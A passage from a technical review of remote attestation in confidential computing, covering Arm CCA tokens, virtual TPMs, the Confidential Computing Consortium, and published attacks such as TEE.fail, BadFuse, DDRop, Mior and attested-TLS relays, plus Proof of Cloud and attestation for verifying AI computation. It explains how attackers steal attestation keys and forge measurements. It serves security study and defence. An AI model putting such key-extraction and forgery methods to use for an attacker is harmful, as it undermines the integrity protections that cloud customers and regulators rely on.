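*Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token* (Frost, Fossati and Mandyam, 2026) describes an attestation report with two parts. The platform token covers the machine's configuration and firmware, including the RMM. An isolated hardware root of trust signs it with the platform's attestation key. The realm token covers one realm and contains the verifier's nonce. The RMM usually signs this token with a separate key that it receives from the hardware root of trust.

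The platform token contains a hash of the public key used to verify the realm token. This prevents an attacker from combining a platform token from a secure machine with a realm token from a compromised one. In a second arrangement, the platform token instead contains a hash of the realm's claims, and the RMM does not sign the realm token.

Arm designs processors that other companies build, so the verifier may need to get the expected measurements and public keys for each chip from a different manufacturer. *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026) proposes a standard format for this information.

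Rezabek and colleagues knew of no CCA hardware on general sale when they wrote their paper, but it is now becoming available. Microsoft says its Cobalt 200 server processor implements CCA, and virtual machines running on it became available in November 2026, according to *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud* (Nori, 2026). Arm describes how Fujitsu uses realms in its MONAKA processor. NVIDIA has been preparing Linux to run realms on its Vera processor, and in November 2026 Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) announced a preview of confidential computing on systems that contain Vera.

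A customer can rent a realm only if the cloud provider has processors that support CCA, runs the RMM and offers realms as a service. It is not clear that any public cloud offers realms yet.

### The four designs compared

| | What is measured | Who measures | Who signs | Who certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | The initial contents of one enclave | The processor | The Quoting Enclave | Intel |
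| AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's initial memory and processor state | The AMD Secure Processor | The AMD Secure Processor | AMD |
| Intel TDX | The virtual machine's initial contents, plus software it loads later | The TDX module at launch, then software in the guest | The TD Quoting Enclave, an SGX enclave | Intel |
| Arm CCA | The platform's firmware and the realm's initial contents, plus later measurements from the realm | The bootloader for the platform, the RMM for the realm, then software in the realm | The hardware root of trust for the platform, usually the RMM for the realm | The chip's manufacturer or another endorser |

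### Bringing the TPM back

A virtual machine may run for months and load most of its software after launch. SEV-SNP's launch measurement does not cover this software, so operators often add a virtual TPM, whose PCRs let the guest use measured boot. But if the virtual TPM runs in the host's software, the customer has to trust the host again.

A virtual TPM can run inside the confidential virtual machine, where neither the host nor the guest's own operating system can reach it. SEV-SNP allows this by dividing a guest into four privilege levels. A small program called a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) runs at the highest level and contains the virtual TPM, while the operating system runs at a lower one. Even an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel cannot read the virtual TPM's keys.

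A physical TPM comes with a certificate from its manufacturer. Here the processor's attestation report takes the certificate's place, and the verifier checks it in four steps:

1. AMD's certificates show that the report comes from a genuine processor.
2. The launch measurement shows that the expected SVSM was loaded, and the privilege level in the report shows that the SVSM requested it.
3. The report contains a hash that ties it to the virtual TPM's public key.
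4. That key leads to the signature on the virtual TPM's quote, which contains the PCRs.

The PCRs are therefore only as trustworthy as the SVSM and the processor beneath it. The verifier also needs to know what the SVSM's code does. Some cloud providers supply the software at this level, and Rezabek and colleagues note that Microsoft's version on Azure was not always open source. A customer could see the measurement of such software but could not tell what the measured code did. Thijsman and colleagues also find that cloud providers do not always offer attestation evidence for the whole software stack.

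### The Confidential Computing Consortium

By 2019, several incompatible kinds of TEE were in use or in development. That August, the Linux Foundation's *New Cross-Industry Effort to Advance Computational Trust and Security* (2019) announced plans for a consortium to promote TEEs and build shared software. Ten companies committed to the work: Alibaba, Arm, Baidu, Google Cloud, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Red Hat, Swisscom and Tencent.

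The consortium formally began on 17 October 2019. The Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) lists Alibaba, Arm, Google Cloud, Huawei, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat as premier members. Baidu, ByteDance, Decentriq, Fortanix, Kindite, Oasis Labs, Swisscom, Tencent and VMware joined as general members. AMD was on neither list. Members' dues fund the consortium, which has a governing board and a technical advisory council.

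The 2019 announcements described confidential computing as processing encrypted data in memory without exposing it to the rest of the system. The consortium later defined it as protecting data in use by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested TEE.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's first three projects were Intel's development kit for SGX, Microsoft's Open Enclave and Red Hat's Enarx. Open Enclave lets developers write one program for several kinds of TEE, and Enarx had a similar aim. Enarx has had little maintenance since Profian, the company behind it, shut down in 2023, according to Thijsman and colleagues. A newer project, Coconut SVSM, develops a service module that can contain a virtual TPM. In its newsletter on May's work, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) reported that Coconut's developers were still working on permanent storage for the virtual TPM. Without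 it, the virtual TPM loses its keys when the machine restarts.

Much of the consortium's attestation work in 2026 is guidance for companies. One paper describes three levels of adoption: switching on the hardware, connecting attestation to a company's existing systems, and setting policies for each workload. The consortium is also drafting a guide to releasing keys only after successful attestation. Its technical council discussed the cloud provider's renewed role in attestation. Early SGX users could largely leave the provider out, but a verifier of a modern confidential virtual machine may need evidence and expected values from the provider too.

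In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium invited comments on MITRE's draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a framework for checking workloads continuously rather than only at launch. The draft comes from a working group founded by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary.

The consortium mainly hosts software and explains how to use confidential computing, while the TCG and the IETF write specifications. The TCG specifies roots of trust such as the TPM and DICE, and its guidance on deploying attestation, *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), is in draft. The IETF standardises the roles and message formats used in attestation. Arm bases its tokens on an IETF format, although Frost and colleagues stress that their description of the tokens is not an IETF standard. AMD, Intel and Arm still decide what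 their own reports contain, so a verifier that accepts all three needs separate code and separate trusted keys for each.

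## Attacks that forge the attestation of confidential virtual machines

A verifier that accepts an attestation report assumes that nobody has stolen the signing key, that the measurement describes the software actually running, and that the report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers showed how each assumption can fail for confidential virtual machines.

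| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the verifier wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access to one server and control of its software | SGX and TDX quotes signed outside any TEE |
| BadFuse | Control of the software and firmware of a first-generation SEV-SNP server | SEV-SNP reports that claim any firmware version |
| DDRop | Brief physical access to a server and control of its software | A TDX report with a false launch measurement |
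| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | An SEV-SNP report with a false launch measurement |
| Attested TLS relay | Control of the network route and, against stronger designs, a key taken from a TEE | A genuine report from a different machine |

### Stolen keys

Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the traffic between processor and memory cannot read the data but can see when a value repeats at that address. If a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address, only two ciphertexts ever appear there, and an observer who learns what one means also knows what the other means.

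Wilke notes in a dissertation on these weaknesses that SGX and TDX stop software from reading the ciphertext, while SEV-SNP originally stopped software only from changing it. AMD later added an option, ciphertext hiding, that also blocks reading. These restrictions apply only to software, so they do not stop a device on the memory bus.

An earlier estimate put the cost of such a device at about $170,000. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, brought the cost below $1,000 in October 2025 with second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could buy. It was the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The attack targeted the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies for each processor and which is used to certify the Quoting Enclave's attestation key.

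That key makes ECDSA signatures. Each signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s × k = h + r × d (modulo a public number n)

where h is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key and k is a secret number chosen afresh for every signature. Anyone who learns a single k can solve the equation for d. To compute a signature, the software looks up entries in a table, and successive pieces of k determine which entries it uses. Because the encryption is deterministic, the researchers could match the ciphertext of each lookup to an entry in the table and so reconstruct k. One signature was enough.

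The team used the stolen key to certify its own attestation keys and sign quotes for SGX enclaves and TDX virtual machines that did not exist. As in SGAxe five years earlier, the key came from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated fully up to date, but this time there was no newer version for a verifier to require. Intel indicated that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

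The forged quotes also let the researchers defeat the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs without stealing a key from Nvidia. A GPU can sign a report about itself, but the customer relies on the confidential virtual machine to show that the GPU is attached to it. With a forged quote, the researchers presented a report from a GPU in a different computer as if that GPU were attached. Two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

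Chuang and colleagues also examined BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A dishonest operator could read its secret configuration and trade ahead of its users without detection. On the Secret Network, the researchers skipped attestation and took a private key directly from the application's enclave, which gave them the master key protecting the whole network's data. Replacing Intel's attestation keys would not have prevented this. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, which offer ciphertext hiding, they recovered a signing key from software inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation keys, which are held in the Secure Processor.

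In BadFuse, published in May 2026, Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, without touching the hardware. Every versioned key on a chip is derived from that seed, so an attacker who has it can sign attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released.

The attack has two stages. The first, MilanLaunchy, runs unauthorised code on the Secure Processor by exploiting a flaw in how the chip's permanent start-up code decrypts firmware. AMD cannot change that code, so in 2021 it stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the firmware's version number. Milan chips do not block downgrades, so an attacker can still exploit the flaw by installing old firmware, but this alone yields only the old version's keys. The second stage gets around this limit by recovering the seed, which AMD stores in fuses,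 elements in the chip that can be set once and never reset. The chip stops later firmware from reading these fuses but not from writing to them, and Shen and Qin found two ways to learn the seed through write access.

AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was needed, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) adds that the first stage is impossible on modern firmware. This is true but of little use to a verifier, because the host chooses which firmware to install. The 2021 fix limited attackers to keys for an old firmware version, and BadFuse removes that limit.

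Requiring a newer firmware version therefore no longer protects a verifier from a forger with a Milan chip. The verifier could refuse all Milan chips, since AMD certifies each processor family separately, or accept only individual chips it has reason to trust. Most of Shen and Qin's remedies would change the hardware or its permanent start-up code, which would help future processors more than those already sold. They found that AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips have an extra firmware check that blocks the first stage of the attack.

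### False measurements under a genuine key

An attacker who can change what the processor signs can forge an attestation without the signing key. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) does this on TDX, which does not guarantee that a memory read returns the most recently written data. The attack uses a memory interposer built from $159 worth of parts to discard selected writes, so the processor goes on using the old data.

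Earlier DDR5 interposers, including the one in TEE.fail, could only observe memory traffic and had to slow the memory down. DDRop runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

The TDX module keeps tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. When it creates a new table, it first writes blank entries. The researchers discarded those writes, which left their own entries in the table and let a virtual machine they controlled reach any address in the server's memory. They used this access to replace their machine's launch measurement, MRTD, with that of a legitimate workload. When the machine requested a report, the TDX module included the false measurement. The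 report was otherwise authentic, so a virtual machine with a backdoor passed as the legitimate workload.

TDX has an optional mode that adds a cryptographic check on memory contents. This check stops the attacker from tampering with other customers' machines, but not from falsifying the measurement of their own, because the attacker's machine writes with the correct encryption key. In the default mode, the researchers could also switch a victim's machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt. They copied its memory in readable form, then restored the original data, which left the victim's attestation unchanged.

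The team demonstrated forged attestation only on TDX, though DDRop can also interfere with memory writes on SEV-SNP and on server versions of SGX. The team disclosed the attack to Intel and AMD before publication.

*Mior* (2026), from a group at ETH Zurich, achieves a similar forgery on SEV-SNP from software. The attack targets the Secure Processor's setup of the Reverse Map Table, which records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The attackers change the chip's internal routing so that the Secure Processor's writes go to a device they control. Start-up finishes without an error, but part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, remains unset.

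The hypervisor can then rewrite the protections. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team enabled debugging on a virtual machine that prohibited it, which let them read and write its memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, and the Secure Processor signed reports containing the false value. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding switched on.

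These results come from a single Zen 5 processor whose BIOS the researchers had modified. They suspect that Zen 3 and Zen 4 are vulnerable too but could not test them. It is fair to assume an attacker can modify the BIOS, because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers even when the BIOS is malicious.

AMD treated Mior as a flaw to repair. It lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. Customers must then wait for their server maker to provide a BIOS update, the same kind of delay that kept the SGAxe key valid. Once the fix is installed, a verifier should be able to require the new version. DDRop can't be fixed this way because the weakness is in the memory encryption hardware.

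Fabricked, an earlier attack by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, also targeted the chip's internal routing. It misled the Secure Processor during start-up and allowed them to forge reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* traces the flaw to a missing check in the Secure Processor's firmware. The Mior team describes the flaw it exploited as separate, and the fix for Fabricked did not prevent Mior. Skyfall, disclosed in the same week as Mior, lets a hypervisor read data from SEV-SNP virtual machines but does not forge attestation.

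### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Clients usually reach a confidential virtual machine through TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. TLS shows that a server holds a particular key, and an attestation report shows that a protected machine is running particular software. Attested TLS combines the two checks. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that both checks can succeed and still be useless if they apply to different machines.

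Suppose an attacker controls the network route between a client and a confidential virtual machine. When the client asks for a report containing its nonce, the attacker's server accepts the connection, passes the nonce to the genuine virtual machine, and returns the genuine report. The client finds the right measurement and its own nonce in the report, then sends its data to the attacker. If the attacker forwards the requests to the real service, the client still gets correct answers.

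A better design also puts the server's public key in the report. The attacker then needs the matching private key, which should never leave the TEE. But an attacker who extracts it once can set up a server elsewhere with the same key and keep requesting fresh reports from the genuine machine.

In January 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and two colleagues presented an analysis of these relay attacks to an IETF working group. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that they tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection and none prevented the relay. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* names four affected systems: Meta's Private Processing (which handles AI requests from WhatsApp), Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI's own platform,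 and a demonstration from the Confidential Computing Consortium.

The risk differs between the systems. According to Sardar (2026), Meta's system ties the report only to a nonce from the client's TLS connection. Sardar adds that an extensive review by the security company Trail of Bits, which did not use formal methods, had not prevented the problem. For Cocos AI, the attacker must first extract a TLS key from the TEE, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) still rates that flaw 7.5 out of 10 and gives no complete workaround.

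In a related attack called diversion, the attacker steers the client, without a relay, to a second confidential virtual machine that runs the same software on another computer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that this is dangerous only if the attacker can physically attack the second computer, because otherwise its TEE protects the data as well as the first computer's would. After TEE.fail, we have to assume that anyone who owns a suitable server can physically attack it.

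All seven methods produce the report while the two sides are still setting up the connection. One remedy is to wait until setup is finished and tie the report to a value that both sides derive from the connection's shared secrets. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the real server, so their values do not match.

Gu and colleagues propose a different remedy, TLSLatch, which attests the temporary key that the server creates for each connection and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds, so a stolen long-term key is no longer enough. They tested it on a confidential virtual machine from the chipmaker Hygon, where small requests took 57% to 66% less time than with a method that wraps one encrypted connection inside another. In their general model, an attacker can still succeed with the service's credentials and a protected machine that the client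 would accept, if the attacker can read the data that arrives there. Even when the report is tied to the connection, the client cannot determine who has custody of the machine.

### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD says SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand hardware tampering. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declined to mitigate another attack, which needs access to the motherboard, for the same reason it gave after TEE.fail. A practical case for this limit is that large cloud companies guard their data centres, and protecting hundreds of gigabytes of memory against replay would bring back the overhead that led Intel to drop this protection from server versions of SGX.

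De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider", and the provider has physical access. A dishonest technician could install an interposer, or someone could add one while the server is in transit. Law enforcement could also compel a provider to give access. DDRop requires only one short visit, after which the attacker can do the rest through software.

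Chuang and colleagues attribute the problem more to how people use the products than to what the vendors promise. Intel and AMD disclaim full protection against physical attack, but many blockchain projects let anyone join with a server at home if it presents a valid attestation report. AMD's assumption about physical access may be reasonable for a company renting from a large cloud, but it is false for these projects. The report does not show whether a server is in a cloud data center or someone's home.

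The dispute can affect even cautious cloud customers. As with the stolen SGX keys, an attacker can use a key taken from any eligible Intel server to deceive a customer whose own server is well guarded. Checking that the processor is genuine does not exclude machines in an attacker's possession, so a verifier has to exclude them some other way.

AMD has not applied its rule strictly either. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack on the Secure Processor that needs physical access and falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model, yet AMD released firmware mitigations as an extra layer of defence. Firmware could address that flaw, but changing how a processor encrypts its memory would probably require a new chip.

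### Proof of Cloud

If the processor's report cannot establish where a machine is, someone else has to vouch for its location. Rezabek and colleagues propose that the cloud provider do this through the TPM in each server. Their Proof of Cloud adds the provider's evidence to the processor maker's:

1. The provider certifies the TPMs in its own servers.
2. On a server rented without the provider's hypervisor, a dynamic root of trust measures the customer's host software into the TPM, which releases its attestation key only if the measurements match the approved state.
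3. The verifier obtains both a TDX quote and a TPM quote, and compares the TDX runtime registers with the corresponding PCRs to check that both describe the same virtual machine on the same server.

A TDX quote from a computer in someone's garage would lack the matching TPM evidence. The third step is meant to stop an attacker from combining the TPM quote of a genuine, rented cloud server with a TDX quote from elsewhere. The researchers proved that the protocol resists this attack under their assumptions, and built a version for TDX on Google Cloud.

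Those assumptions make the data centre part of the TCB. The proposal treats the provider as a neutral party that would lose more in reputation and business than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. This argument is plausible for a large company as a whole but weaker for one bribed technician, and it does not address a provider acting under a court order. Proof of Cloud lets a remote user check which provider has custody of the machine, but the user must still trust that provider.

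The protocol does not yet work on SEV-SNP, which lacks runtime registers, so AMD would need to extend its attestation. The researchers expect it to work on Arm CCA without changes to the protocol's logic.

*TEE Anchor* takes a similar approach but has an organisation endorse the machines that belong to it. A stricter option is to approve individual processors in known locations and reject all others. Several blockchain projects began adopting location checks and allowlists after TEE.fail.

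### When the owner is the party being checked

Some people also want to use attestation to verify AI computation for a regulator or a treaty partner. A developer could, in principle, prove that a machine ran an approved program without handing over its model or data. But while cloud customers use attestation because they distrust the host, the host mostly has reason to behave. When attestation is used to verify AI computation, the party under suspicion is the hardware's owner, who may have a great deal to gain from a false report.

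The closest tested cases are the blockchain networks in TEE.fail, whose operators hold the machines and profit from cheating. Verification did poorly in those cases, and a state or a large AI developer would have far more money and time than a hobbyist with $1,000. The Nvidia result is especially relevant because large AI models run mainly on GPUs or similar chips. An owner who forged the virtual machine's quote could present evidence from one GPU while running something else on another.

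Proof of Cloud would help if the computation ran in a data centre operated by a company that both sides trusted. If the developer runs its own data centre, the provider vouching for the hardware is the party being checked, and the economic argument for its honesty no longer applies. A regulator would then need physical safeguards that the owner does not control, such as inspections or tamper-evident enclosures around the processors and memory. It would also need a way to find undeclared machines, since attestation describes only the machines that take part in it.
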